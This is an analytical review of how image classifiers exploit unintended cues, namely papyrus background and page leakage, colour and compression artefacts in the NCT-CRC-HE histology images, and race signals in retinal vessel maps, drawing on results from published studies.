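| Version of the fragments | Scribe retrieval, top-1 (%) | Scribe retrieval, mAP (%) | Page retrieval, top-1 (%) | Page retrieval, mAP (%) | Writer identification, accuracy (%) |
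|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbinarised ("colour") | 74.0 | 26.6 | 61.8 | 24.9 | 28.7 |
| Binarised, Sauvola | 47.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 28.2 |
| Binarised, neural network | 28.2 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 6.0 | 27.8 |

Learned binarising cut top-1 accuracy in scribe retrieval by 46 points but accuracy in identification by less than one.

The "colour" fragments may be greyscale. Peer and Sablatnig call the unbinarised fragments "colour", but Cilia and colleagues write that they converted every colour image to greyscale before releasing the dataset. If Peer and Sablatnig used the fragments as released, their networks had no hue to work with. The difference between the versions would then come from the brightness and texture of the papyrus, which binarising also removes.

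### Most of the hits came from the query's own page

Any fragment from the query's page is also by the query's scribe, and the scribe and page scores come from the same rankings. Subtracting the page score from the scribe score therefore gives the share of queries whose top result was by the right scribe but from a different page. With unbinarised fragments, the top result was by the right scribe for 74.0% of queries and from the same page for 61.8%. That leaves only 12.2% with a correct match from a different page, the kind of match a papyrologist would want from the program.

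Matches between different pages made up 16.6% of queries after Sauvola binarising and 14.0% after learned binarising. Binarising did not make these matches rarer, so the whole fall in top-1 accuracy, from 74.0% to 28.2%, came from lost matches within a page.

Binarising may also have made the networks worse at matching handwriting. The top-ranked fragment came from a different page than the query for 38% of queries with unbinarised fragments and 86% after learned binarising. Among such queries, the share whose top-ranked fragment was by the right scribe fell from 32% without binarising to 24% with Sauvola's method and 16% with the learned one. Binarising may have removed some of the handwriting, or the unbinarised networks may have used background features that several images of one scribe's work share.

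Still, the simplest explanation for the whole table is split leakage combined with a background cue. In retrieval, the search set contained dozens of fragments with the same fibres and lighting as the query, and the unbinarised networks could use these similarities. Binarising removed much of that information. In identification, the training set contained no fragments from the same pages as the test fragments, so recognising the page helped little and removing the background barely reduced performance.

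The ranking of the two binarising methods also fits this explanation. Peer and Sablatnig note that Sauvola's method leaves traces of the papyrus structure, whereas the neural network removes most of them. Page retrieval was more than twice as accurate with Sauvola's method as with the neural network, while identification accuracy was nearly the same.

Peer and Sablatnig conclude that their network relied on background structures for retrieval, and they call for further study of what such networks learn from colour images. *KaiRacters* (Peer, Sablatnig and colleagues, 2024), a later paper written with two papyrologists, describes the earlier result in the same way.

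Five of the 23 scribes have only one papyrus each in the dataset. Every correct match for their fragments comes from the same papyrus, so scribe retrieval is almost the same task as page retrieval. A score averaged over all queries counts these matches as if the model had recognised the scribe's handwriting.

### Other differences between retrieval and identification

Keeping pages apart is not the only way in which the two tasks differ, and the other differences weaken the inference.

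Each retrieval network trained on only about five of the scribes and then had to compare scribes it had never seen, whereas the identification network trained on many more scribes and had to name those same scribes. Peer and Sablatnig suggest that training on fewer scribes may have made it harder for the retrieval networks to learn general features of handwriting. They also think the scribes with one page each may have led the networks to learn features of the damage. With so few scribes and pages, the background alone may be enough to tell the training scribes apart.

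The tasks also use the network's output differently. Retrieval compares the numerical descriptions of two fragments directly, so a strong background feature affects every comparison. Identification uses a final layer, trained on the scribes' names, that weights each feature.

The identification scores are also low, so they have less room to fall. One scribe, Dios, has more than 700 of the 6,498 fragments, so a program that always answered "Dios" would be right about 11% of the time. An unbinarised network may also lose accuracy on new pages because it learned backgrounds that don't recur there, while a binarised network may lose about as much because some strokes are missing. Both would then score near 28%, even though binarising had damaged the writing.

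The page split did not remove every shared background either. According to *KaiRacters*, all 15 images attributed to Dios come from a single large document. Splitting by image would put parts of that document in both training and testing, with the same papyrus and probably similar photography. In *Writer Identification from Handwriting on Greek Papyri*, Cilia, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024) found Dios unusually easy to recognise in greyscale fragments. Their four networks scored between 87% and 98% when distinguishing Dios from the scribe Abraamios, but only 64% to 68% when distinguishing Abraamios from Dioscorus. They attribute the high scores to the large number of samples for both Dios and Abraamios, and a shared background might have helped too. But Peer and colleagues also found Dios among the easiest scribes to recognise from binarised letters, so uniform handwriting within one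 document is probably part of the reason.

A fairly easy test would settle much of this. Someone could remove the fragments of each query's own page from its ranking and rescore the same retrieval networks. If the unbinarised version kept a large lead, page matching could not explain it. Removing every fragment from the same document would be better still, because of cases like Dios.

### When binarising damages the handwriting

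The obvious alternative explanation is that binarising damaged the writing. If a program erases many of the strokes, retrieval will get worse whether or not the network used the background. This can happen with old material. *BiNet* (2019), a study of binarising the Dead Sea Scrolls, shows close-ups of ink and damaged background with no visible difference in intensity, so no brightness threshold could separate them.

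Akt and colleagues measured how much the choice of binarisation method matters. They binarised the 50 images of GRK-Papyri in many ways and trained a new network on small patches of writing from each version. For classification, they took two images per scribe as references and assigned each of the other 30 images to the scribe of the most similar reference. Because the result depended heavily on which references they chose, they averaged over 500 random choices. The table lists some of their results with each method's F-measure for finding ink, which comes from their separate test on ten other papyrus images.

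| Binarising method | F-measure | Classification, top-1 (%) | Retrieval, top-1 (%) | Retrieval, mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otsu (one threshold per page) | 23.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 | 24.1 |
| Sauvola (local threshold) | 57.3 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 31.4 |
| DeepOtsu (learned) | 72.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| DP-LinkNet (learned) | 79.8 | 46.3 | 52.0 | 40.9 |
| Robin (learned) | 67.3 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 42.4 |

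Classification accuracy was more than twice as high with Robin as with Otsu's method. Robin reached 49.0% only after Akt and colleagues had trained it on images altered to look like papyrus, and it scored 34.6% without them. DeepOtsu had a higher F-measure than Robin on ink pixels but was 15 points worse at recognising scribes.

The dataset is very small. The standard deviation across the random choices of reference images was between seven and nine points for the best methods, so the gap between Robin and DP-LinkNet could easily be due to chance. The 26.5-point gap between Robin and Otsu is much less likely to be.

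Bad binarising can turn papyrus black as well as erase strokes. Akt and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.8 decibels for Otsu's method, which corresponds to roughly half of all pixels being wrong. Ink covers much less than half of a page, so most of those errors must be papyrus that turned black. The resulting image has no colour, but much of the background remains as blotches that a network may treat as writing.

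Damaged handwriting alone is unlikely to explain the results on PapyRow. In the experiments by Akt and colleagues, switching from Otsu to Robin raised classification by 26.5 points and top-1 retrieval by 28, so the quality of the handwriting image affected both tasks about equally. On PapyRow, learned binarisation lowered the score by 46 points in one task and 0.9 in the other. However, the two studies used different networks, and the damage may account for part of the loss in retrieval.

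Akt and colleagues did not include unbinarised images in their comparison. Their results show that poor binarising is much worse than good binarising, but not whether good binarising is better or worse than not binarising.

### An earlier study in which binarising helped

Christlein, Marthot-Santaniello and colleagues (2022) did make that comparison on the same 50 images in *Writer Retrieval and Writer Identification in Greek Papyri*, and got the opposite result from Peer and Sablatnig. They described each image by small local features and ranked the other 49 by their similarity to it.

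| Method | Retrieval, top-1 (%) | Retrieval, mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbinarised image, standard features | 28 | 30.3 |
| Binarised by an older contrast-based method | 40 | 30.5 |
| Binarised by a neural network | 46 | 36.5 |
| Binarised by a neural network, features only on ink | 48 | 42.8 |
| Binarised by a neural network, learned features | 52 | 42.2 |

With 50 queries, the improvement from 28% to 46% means nine more correct answers. The older binarising method found six more correct first matches but hardly changed the mAP. The neural network's gain is more convincing because it shows in both measures.

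The disagreement with Peer and Sablatnig probably has two main causes. One is that Christlein and colleagues treated each image as a single item, so the search set never contained dozens of other fragments of the query image, and recognising the background could seldom produce a correct answer. A few images came from the same document, and the closest match was between two parts of one document by the notary Andreas. But another of the closest matches was between two pieces of a document by Victor that are now in different collections. Christlein and colleagues describe the two photographs as totally different, so the similarity must have come mostly from the writing.

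The other likely cause is that the two systems use the background differently. The local features in the 2022 study (SIFT, a standard way of describing small distinctive points in an image) are computed without scribes' names. Many of the points fall on fibres and holes, and they enter the description of the page along with the points on the letters. These background points are mostly noise, and binarising removes them. Peer and Sablatnig trained their network on whole fragments labelled with scribes' names, so it could learn which background features went with which names.

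Both results can therefore be right. Background can hurt a system that only collects features when it has to match different pages, and help a trained network when the search set includes fragments of the same page. To separate the effect of the system from that of the search set, researchers would have to run both systems on both kinds of search set, which neither paper does. A year before Peer and Sablatnig's paper, Christlein and colleagues warned that results on PapyRow's separate lines are no longer independent of the image and that background artefacts could bias them.

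*KaiRacters* used whole images again, with 120 binarised samples by the 23 scribes, and reached a top-1 accuracy of 56.5% and an mAP of 39.4%. That mAP is well above the 26.6% for unbinarised fragments, but a whole image has far more writing than a single row, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of binarising.

### The ICDAR 2017 competition

Papyri are an extreme case, and the datasets are small. *ICDAR2017 Competition on Historical Document Writer Identification (Historical-WI)* (Fiel, Kleber and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger test, held as a competition at ICDAR, a conference on document analysis. The pages, mostly letters, came from the digital archive of the university library in Basel. The test set has five pages by each of 720 writers, from the 13th to the 20th century, and the training set has three pages by each of 394 other writers. The organisers supplied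 every page in colour and in binarised form, and the teams chose which to use.

Five institutions entered six methods. A random ranking would have a top-1 accuracy of about 0.1%, because each query has four correct answers among 3,599 pages.

| Method | Input | Top-1 (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tébessa II | binarised, then smoothed | 76.4 | 55.6 |
| Groningen | binarised | 76.1 | 54.2 |
| Tébessa I | binarised | 74.4 | 52.5 |
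| Hamburg | not the binarised pages | 67.1 | 46.9 |
| Barcelona | greyscale | 67.0 | 45.9 |
| Fribourg | crops of the page, version not stated | 47.8 | 30.7 |

The three methods that definitely used binarised pages took the first three places. A program can therefore do well on this test without colour, and access to the background wasn't enough for Hamburg or Barcelona to win.

The results can't show that binarising helped, because no team entered the same method with both colour and binarised images. The Groningen method measures angles along the edges of the ink, Barcelona's counts patterns of light and dark around each pixel, and Fribourg's is a deep network. Any of these differences could explain the gaps. Fribourg probably came last more because deep networks are hard to train on this dataset, a difficulty Fiel and colleagues mention, than because of colour.

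The competition avoided PapyRow's main problem because each item in the search set was a whole page. Some pages by the same writer still came from one correspondence and could share paper and ink. Even so, Fiel and colleagues show a pair of pages from one correspondence for which no method placed any page by the right writer among its first ten results.

Anyone could now run one method on both versions of the Basel pages, but researchers have usually reported results only for the binarised version. Peer, Kleber and Sablatnig (2023) did this in *Towards Writer Retrieval for Historical Datasets*, and gave comparability with earlier work as their reason. That is sensible for ranking methods, but readers can seldom tell from new results on this dataset what colour would have added.

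Binarising also remains the norm on newer collections, and it doesn't remove everything that pages from one source have in common. Peer, Scius-Bertrand and colleagues (2026) present 20,898 pages of letters to and from the Swiss reformer Heinrich Bullinger in *Bullingerdb*. They chose a binarising method by looking at the results of several on 50 pages. No writer appears in both training and testing, but the test set has 16,502 pages from 8,160 letters, and each page is a query against all the others. The search set therefore often includes another page of the same letter, probably written with the same pen within a day or so. Their best mAP was 78.3%. Matches within a letter should matter little for Bullinger, who has 2,986 pages, but they are the only correct answers for a writer with just one letter in the collection.

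## Classifying colon tissue from colour alone

On papyri, the background mostly revealed which page a fragment came from. In NCT-CRC-HE, a widely used collection of colon tissue images, colour correlates with the tissue class itself, in new patients as well as in the training patients. A program given only the colours in each image, without their positions, identifies the tissue correctly about four times in five.

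### Stained slides and stain normalisation

Thin slices of tissue are nearly transparent, so laboratories dye them before examining them under a microscope. The most common dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns muscle, connective tissue and the rest of the cell various shades of pink. A scanner then photographs the whole slide, and researchers cut the image into patches.

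The same kind of tissue can look different in slides from different laboratories. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) traces this to how a laboratory preserves tissue, its dye recipe, the time a slide spends in each dye, and the scanner's calibration and image compression.

Stain normalisation tries to remove these differences by recolouring every image to match a reference. The makers of NCT-CRC-HE used Macenko's method, one of several that Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compare. It starts by turning each colour value I into an optical density,

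OD = −log₁₀(I / 255)

which rises in proportion to the amount of dye. A pixel with a blue value of 128 has a density of about 0.3. Twice as much dye gives 0.6, or a blue value of 64. From the densities of all the pixels, the method estimates the colours of the two dyes and works out how much of each dye every pixel contains. It then redraws the image with the same amounts of dye in the reference colours.

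Even perfect normalisation would leave some colour differences between tissues, because it aims to remove only the differences introduced by the laboratory. A patch full of nuclei holds more haematoxylin than a patch of muscle, so it should still look bluer after normalisation.

### NCT-CRC-HE

Kather, Krisam and colleagues made the collection for *Predicting survival from colorectal cancer histology slides using deep learning* (2019), to train a network to measure how much of each tissue a tumour contains. They outlined by hand regions that each contained a single tissue on 86 slides from archives in Heidelberg and Mannheim, then cut these regions into 100,000 patches, each 224 pixels (about a tenth of a millimetre) wide. The nine classes are fat, empty background, debris, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon lining, stroma (here, the connective tissue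 around a cancer) and the cancer itself.

A separate test set has 7,180 patches from other patients. Later papers give the number of these patients as 50, while the original article gives 25.

Kather and colleagues normalised the images because small differences in the reds and blues had biased the classification. Their network then scored 94.3% on images from the separate patients.

### Scores from colour without cells

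Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, tested how much of this accuracy could be reached from colour alone. Their simplest cue-only baseline reduces each patch to three numbers, its average red, green and blue. Another uses a colour histogram, which divides the 256 levels of each channel into 16 ranges and counts the pixels in each, giving 48 numbers. Shuffling a patch's pixels would change neither description. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the tissue from each description separately. For comparison, they trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on the full patches.

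| Tissue | Average colours (%) | Colour histogram (%) | Network on full patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Fat | 75.2 | 94.2 | 99.3 |
| Mucus | 44.1 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Lymphocytes | 33.6 | 90.2 | 99.7 |
| Cancer | 48.6 | 89.5 | 97.5 |
| Normal lining | 30.5 | 60.5 | 97.6 |
| Debris | 68.7 | 57.5 | 98.2 |
| Smooth muscle | 33.8 | 55.2 | 99.2 |
| Stroma | 20.7 | 46.1 | 80.8 |
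| All test patches | 53.8 | 82.2 | 97.7 |

Random guessing scores 11.1%. The three numbers that give a patch's average colour are enough to recognise background almost perfectly, but for lymphocytes and mucus the mix of colours matters much more than the average. The colour histogram does worst on stroma and smooth muscle, both of which eosin stains pink. It finds nine in ten patches of cancer, the class that would matter most to a doctor.

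The full network learns something beyond the histogram, since it makes about 160 errors on the test set, compared with nearly 1,300 for the histogram model. However, much of the improvement doesn't require training on tissue. Ignatov and Malivenko fitted a simple classifier to the output of an unmodified network trained on everyday photographs, and it scored 92.2%. The specialised tissue models they list, some of them very large, score between 92.9% and 97.0%, so scores on this test reveal little about what a model has learned about pathology.

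### Compression marks and clipped blue values

Some of the differences between the classes have nothing to do with tissue. The patches are TIFF files, but Ignatov and Malivenko found the blocky patterns of JPEG compression in them, so someone must have saved them as JPEGs first. The compression strength also varies with the class. Many fat and background patches appear to have had a quality setting between 30% and 60%, while debris and normal lining patches had more than 70%. This cue arose by accident, unlike the similar one that Stojnić and colleagues deliberately added to ImageNet.

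Ignatov and Malivenko suspect that normalisation also pushed many blue values above the maximum of 255, and that saving the images cut them back to 255. This would happen wherever the calculated optical density was negative. Almost half of the debris patches in the test set have an unnatural blue tint. Debris is also the only class on which the histogram does worse than the three averages, perhaps because its colours differ between the training and test sets.

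Most background patches are so distorted that they no longer show anything biological. They contain hardly any dye from which to estimate the two dye colours, which may be why the method failed on them. A model can still classify them all correctly, and each one counts towards its accuracy.

Ignatov and Malivenko then tested how altering the images affected the accuracy of trained networks. Recompressing the test images at 20% quality lowered the accuracy of DeepCMorph, a large network designed around cell shapes, from 97.0% to 88.1%. The accuracy of their own small network fell only from 97.7% to 96.0%. DeepCMorph was also more sensitive to changes in hue, and they conclude that it relies more on such low-level properties. They may be right, but heavy compression also destroys real detail in the cells. They had also trained the small network with random noise, blur and colour changes, which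 would make it more robust regardless of which features it relied on.

### Why separating the patients did not remove the cue

The histogram model's training data included no patches from the test patients, but fat and mucus had roughly the same colours in both groups of patients, so the rules the model had learned still worked.

Kather and colleagues took the slides for their "external" test set from the Heidelberg tissue bank that also supplied training slides, and they normalised both sets in the same way. Slides from a new hospital would come from a different source and would not have been normalised in that way.

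When Kather and colleagues first divided the 100,000 patches at random, their network scored 98.7%. It scored 94.3% on the separate patients. Some of that gap is probably split leakage, although the two test sets also differ in other ways.

### How much colour normalisation leaves behind

Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, measured how far normalisation weakens the colour cue. They sampled 13,500 patches from an unnormalised version of the collection and recoloured them by six methods. For each version of the sample, they trained a simple classifier on 40 colour statistics and, separately, an EfficientNet-B0 on the full patches. The table shows some of the results.

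| Version of the patches | Colour statistics only (%) | Network on full patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 82.3 | 91.0 |
| StainNet (a neural network) | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Macenko | 78.7 | 89.3 |
| Reinhard | 77.3 | 89.4 |
| Greyscale | 60.4 | 89.5 |

No normalisation method lowered the colour-only score by more than five points. Greyscale lowered it by 22 points to 60.4%, which is still more than five times chance. Rodrigues and colleagues treat greyscale as the limit of colour removal and argue that only tissue structure can then distinguish the classes. Their own baseline contradicts this, because it has no access to structure and must be using the distribution of grey levels, a residual colour cue.

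When Rodrigues and colleagues retrained the network on grey patches, its score fell by 1.5 points, or about 30 of roughly 2,000 test patches, and the difference was not statistically significant. Grey patches evidently contain nearly everything a network needs to score about 90% on this task, but that doesn't mean the network trained in colour ignored colour. The patches were also split at random, so patches from the same patient could be in both the training and test sets, which could have raised all of these scores.

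They also traced the blue tint by dividing each patch's average blue by the sum of its average red and green, which gives 0.5 for neutral grey. In the published normalised collection, 2.3% of debris patches scored 0.8 or more, compared with 0.28% of all patches. They chose the limit of 0.8 to pick out the bluest debris, so the 2.3% means little by itself. But given the class sizes in their sample, about 36 of the 38 patches that reached the limit were debris. No patch in the version without normalisation reached it, and no debris patch did after they reapplied Macenko's method with their own reference image. The fault therefore lies in how the collection's makers applied the method, perhaps in their choice of reference.

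Their evidence on compression is less clear. They trained a classifier on measures of image distortion alone. It scored 55.4% on the published normalised patches, 56.7% when they filtered out the fine detail, where most compression marks lie, and 40.0% when they kept only the fine detail. They conclude that compression is not the main reason the classes are easy to tell apart. That seems fair, but 40% is far above chance, and a full network can detect marks that a few summary measures miss.

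### Colour-only scores on other tissues

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (*Beyond Morphology*, 2026) ran colour-only classifiers in ten settings. They described each image in three ways: by the mean, spread and skewness of each colour channel, by a histogram of red, green and blue, and by a histogram of hue, saturation and brightness. They gave each description to four standard classifiers. The table shows the best of the twelve results for each task, which biases the scores slightly upward. All scores are balanced accuracies, which weight each class equally.

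| Images | Task | Chance (%) | Best colour-only score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (PathMNIST) | nine tissues | 11 | 74 |
| Colon (PathMNIST) | normal or abnormal | 50 | 87 |
| Breast (BreakHis), 40× | benign or malignant | 50 | 77 |
| Breast (BreakHis), 100× | benign or malignant | 50 | 89 |
| Breast (BreakHis), 200× | benign or malignant | 50 | 39 |
| Breast (BreakHis), 40× | four cancer subtypes | 25 | 38 |
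| Breast (BreakHis), 100× | four cancer subtypes | 25 | 34 |
| Breast (BreakHis), 200× | four cancer subtypes | 25 | 35 |
| Lung (LungHist700) | benign or two cancers | 33 | 79 |
| Breast (IDC) | cancer or normal | 50 | 85 |

PathMNIST is NCT-CRC-HE at a lower resolution, so the nine-tissue result is not an independent confirmation. Its 74% is close to the 76.2% balanced accuracy of Ignatov and Malivenko's histogram. The breast and lung results are new evidence, and they show that colour separates benign from malignant tissue much better than it separates similar cancers.

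The 39% at 200× is odd because all twelve results at that magnification lie between 30% and 39%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Kheiri and colleagues describe these scores as close to chance and suggest that colour matters less at high magnification, where the useful details are structural. But reversing every answer would have given 61% to 70%. Either the link between colour and class was reversed in the test images, as in a conflict test, or something went wrong with the labels or the scoring. The 89% at 100× also calls for some caution, because the images at both magnifications come from the same group of patients.

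### Tissue chemistry or laboratory artefact

Ignatov and Malivenko treat the colour signature as a defect of the dataset. Kheiri and colleagues think colour is partly a real sign of disease, because malignant nuclei tend to contain more DNA and so take up more haematoxylin. They propose using colour-only models as a first screening step that takes little compute.

The chemical explanation must be at least partly right. Fat and background remained distinct from the other classes under every normalisation method that Rodrigues and colleagues tried, and the classes that are confused in histogram-based classification mostly stain alike. Histograms also contain some anatomical information, because the share of dark blue pixels is a rough measure of how densely the nuclei are packed, which pathologists also look at. But neither staining nor anatomy explains why fat should have stronger compression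 marks than debris, or why debris should have clipped blue values. The 82.2% therefore reflects both tissue differences and image artefacts, in proportions that can't be determined from the score alone.

Colour statistics gave a higher score on the version without normalisation than after any normalisation, so faulty normalisation can't have created most of the cue. But the original colours combine tissue chemistry with differences in staining between slides. Kather, Halama and Marx (2018) also warn in *NCT CRC HE* that the two published versions don't contain exactly the same image regions, so nobody can compare them patch by patch. Rodrigues and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by normalising the same sample themselves.

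Slides from other hospitals are a better test because tissue chemistry, unlike one laboratory's staining habits, should carry over to them. Tellez and colleagues trained networks to recognise nine types of colon tissue on 54 slides from their hospital in Nijmegen. They then tested the networks on two outside collections, one of which had labels for only six tissue groups. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance), averaged over the classes and five training runs.

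| Training images | LabPON laboratory | Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, with rotation and mirroring | 0.556 | 0.701 |
| Greyscale, with rotation and mirroring | 0.934 | 0.798 |
| Greyscale, with random changes to shape, sharpness, brightness and contrast | 0.972 | 0.884 |
| Colour, with the same changes and random changes to each dye | 0.973 | 0.895 |

The network trained on unaltered colours was barely better than chance at LabPON, while a network of the same design trained on grey images did well. Much of what the colour network had learned was therefore useless or misleading outside Nijmegen. Some of the drop may be due to distribution shift, since unfamiliar colours could also disrupt a network's recognition of shapes.

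Randomly varying the brightness and contrast made the greyscale network rely less on the cue that remained in the grey levels. It then scored almost the same as the best-ranked colour network, so for these tissues colour added little that carried over to other laboratories. Tellez and colleagues are more positive about colour because they looked at four tasks, and their best greyscale method ranked only twelfth overall.

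Networks trained on NCT-CRC-HE also do worse on slides from other sources. *STARC-9* (2025), which introduces a newer collection of colon tissue, reports that these networks scored below 90% on independent slides from Stanford. The drop could come from colour, compression, different labelling or more varied tissue.

The most direct experiment would be to train the colour-histogram classifier on NCT-CRC-HE and test it on the same tissues from another hospital. A score that stayed near 80% would suggest that the colour differences come from tissue chemistry, while a fall towards 11% would suggest staining and image processing. Ignatov and Malivenko, Rodrigues and colleagues, and Kheiri and colleagues each trained and tested within a single collection.

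PLISM is a public dataset in which the tissue stays nearly constant while the colour changes. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it contains neighbouring slices of 46 human tissue types, stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven machines. Researchers could use it to measure how much of the colour variation comes from the tissue and how much from the laboratory.

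### Hospital signatures in slides

A laboratory's colours become a shortcut when its cases also differ from those of other laboratories. Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with more than 20,000 slides from many hospitals. Across six types of cancer, the average area under the curve was between 0.964 and 0.998. A network that received only clinical information about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the higher scores.

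Normalisation reduced the signature but didn't remove it. The average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and method, and greyscale conversion lowered the average most. Texture measures, which describe how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related, still differed strongly between hospitals after normalisation.

Howard and colleagues also added an artificial staining artefact to 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital in Pittsburgh. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.00. It still reached 0.934 after greyscale conversion, so removing the hue left most of the cue in place.

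To see whether this affects medical predictions, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. They did this once with every hospital's slides in both the training and test sets, and once with each hospital's slides in only one of the two. Separating the hospitals lowered the area under the curve by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 characteristics that had been predictable no longer were. For the genetic ancestry of breast cancer patients, the area under the curve fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to chance. Features that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable. Howard and colleagues note that separating hospitals can also hide a real biological relationship if it occurs at only one of them.

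*Biased data, biased AI* (2023) found similar signatures in 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Image features from a network trained on everyday photographs identified a slide's institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify cancers in TCGA, were more than 86% accurate. Training on cancer types may have strengthened the institutional signature because many institutions contributed only certain cancers.

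### Tests of pathology foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a great many slides, usually without diagnostic labels. The foundation model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a smaller model uses the embeddings for a particular task. *HERO* (2026) points out that any hospital, scanner or stain information in the embeddings passes to every model built on them.

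Larger and more varied training sets have not solved the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that their robustness varied widely. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that foundation models' predictions for the same tissue can still change with the scanner.

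PathoROB, a later benchmark, measures the weakness with a robustness index. It takes the patches whose embeddings are most similar to that of a given patch and counts two kinds: SO, those with the same class from another hospital, and OS, those with another class from the same hospital. The index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

and an index below 0.5 means that, among these neighbours, a shared hospital is more common than a shared class.

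*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* applies this index to seven foundation models, which scored between 0.470 and 0.861 as released. The researchers then trained the models further on PLISM to produce similar embeddings for the same spot of tissue under different stains and scanners, which raised the scores to between 0.836 and 0.909. Average accuracy at recognising the tissue class from similar patches changed by no more than half a percentage point, so the models could lose much of their hospital information with little loss of accuracy.

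The researchers used PathoROB to choose which stage of the extra training to keep, so the improvement on that benchmark is probably overstated. They also tested the models on PLISM, with stains or scanners left out of the extra training. After that training, the models picked the matching patch from 256 candidates at least 99% of the time when only the scanner differed, but only 88% to 93% of the time when the stain differed. Part of that gap arises because patches with different stains show neighbouring slices rather than exactly the same cells.

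## Predicting race from retinal images after the colour is removed

Networks could still recognise a slide's hospital after greyscale conversion, because brightness and texture remained. Some developers of eye-disease models removed far more than colour by replacing the photograph with a map of the blood vessels, which they assumed held no information about the colour of the eye. When researchers tested such maps from premature babies, a network could tell Black babies from White babies almost as well as it could from colour photographs.

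### Why the models used vessel maps

In retinopathy of prematurity, blood vessels grow abnormally in the retinas of babies born very early. The disease can cause blindness, so hospitals screen these babies by examining or photographing the fundus, the back surface of the eye. In severe cases the vessels become wide and twisted, and a diagnostic model is meant to rely on these two features.

The colour of the fundus depends largely on melanin, the pigment that also colours skin and hair, and Black babies tend to have darker fundi than White babies. If the disease happened to be more common among the Black babies in a training set, a model could gain accuracy by treating a dark fundus as a sign of disease. A vessel map seemed to prevent this because it shows only where the vessels run.

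In *Not Color Blind*, Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption by training networks to predict each baby's parent-reported race. The test is indirect because race is a social category, not a measurement of pigment. Failure to predict race would have suggested that the maps contained little information about pigmentation, but success does not show where the information about race comes from.

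The researchers used 4,095 photographs of 245 babies, 94 of them Black and 151 White. Three experts had agreed that all the babies had normal retinal vessels, and the researchers left out babies who had been treated for the disease or had siblings in the dataset. About half of the babies were used for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. All the images of one baby stayed in the same set, which prevents split leakage.

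### The area under the precision-recall curve

For each test image, a network gives a probability that the baby is Black, and images with probabilities above a chosen cut-off are classified as showing Black babies. Precision is the share of images above the cut-off that show Black babies, and recall is the share of all images of Black babies that lie above it. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. Precision can be plotted against recall for every possible cut-off, and the area under the resulting curve is 1 if every image of a Black baby ranks above every image of a White baby. This area is nearly the same measure as the average precision used for papyrus fragments, applied to a single ranking of all the test images.

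The chance level for this measure is the share of test images that show Black babies, because a random ranking has about that precision at every cut-off. That share was 523 of 1,350, or 0.387, so a score of 0.39 is about chance level, equivalent to 0.5 for the area under the ROC curve.

Coyner and colleagues also scored the predictions by infant, using the median probability across each baby's images. The test babies had about 19 images each, so the median cancels many single-image errors, and the infant-level scores are much higher than the image-level scores. Because the infant-level scores come from only 70 babies, small differences between those scores are unreliable.

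### Stripping the maps step by step

The researchers removed information in four stages:

1. In segmentation, a U-Net (a network that assigns a value to every pixel) estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a main artery or vein. The map stores this probability as a grey level from 0 to 255, so a pixel with a 20% chance of being vessel has a level of about 50.
2. Thresholding sets every pixel below a chosen level to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A threshold of 200 keeps only pixels with a probability of at least 78%.
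3. Binarising sets every remaining pixel above 0 to 255, which removes differences in brightness between vessels.
4. Thinning, or skeletonising, reduces each vessel in the binarised map to a line one pixel wide, which removes differences in width.

The researchers applied 11 thresholds and made a grey, a binarised and a thinned version at each. They also made these three versions of two further sets, one with only levels up to 10 and the other with only levels from 75 to 150. Including the colour photographs, this gave 40 kinds of image, and they trained and tested a separate network on each. The scores therefore measure how much a network can extract from each kind of image, and unfamiliar test images can't explain a drop.

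The network for colour photographs scored 0.999 at the image level and 1.000 at the infant level. The table gives the scores for the maps in the same order.

| Grey levels kept | Grey map | Binarised | Thinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.938 / 0.995 | 0.960 / 0.999 | 0.882 / 0.980 |
| 50 and above | 0.844 / 0.978 | 0.846 / 0.986 | 0.809 / 0.972 |
| 100 and above | 0.809 / 0.976 | 0.810 / 0.950 | 0.762 / 0.943 |
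| 150 and above | 0.773 / 0.933 | 0.781 / 0.969 | 0.756 / 0.945 |
| 200 and above | 0.710 / 0.929 | 0.679 / 0.839 | 0.705 / 0.902 |
| 220 and above | 0.562 / 0.667 | 0.638 / 0.840 | 0.611 / 0.863 |
| 240 and above | 0.450 / 0.669 | 0.463 / 0.504 | 0.451 / 0.549 |
| 250 and above | 0.406 / 0.515 | 0.394 / 0.382 | 0.397 / 0.394 |
| None (black image) | 0.390 / 0.397 | 0.390 / 0.397 | 0.390 / 0.397 |
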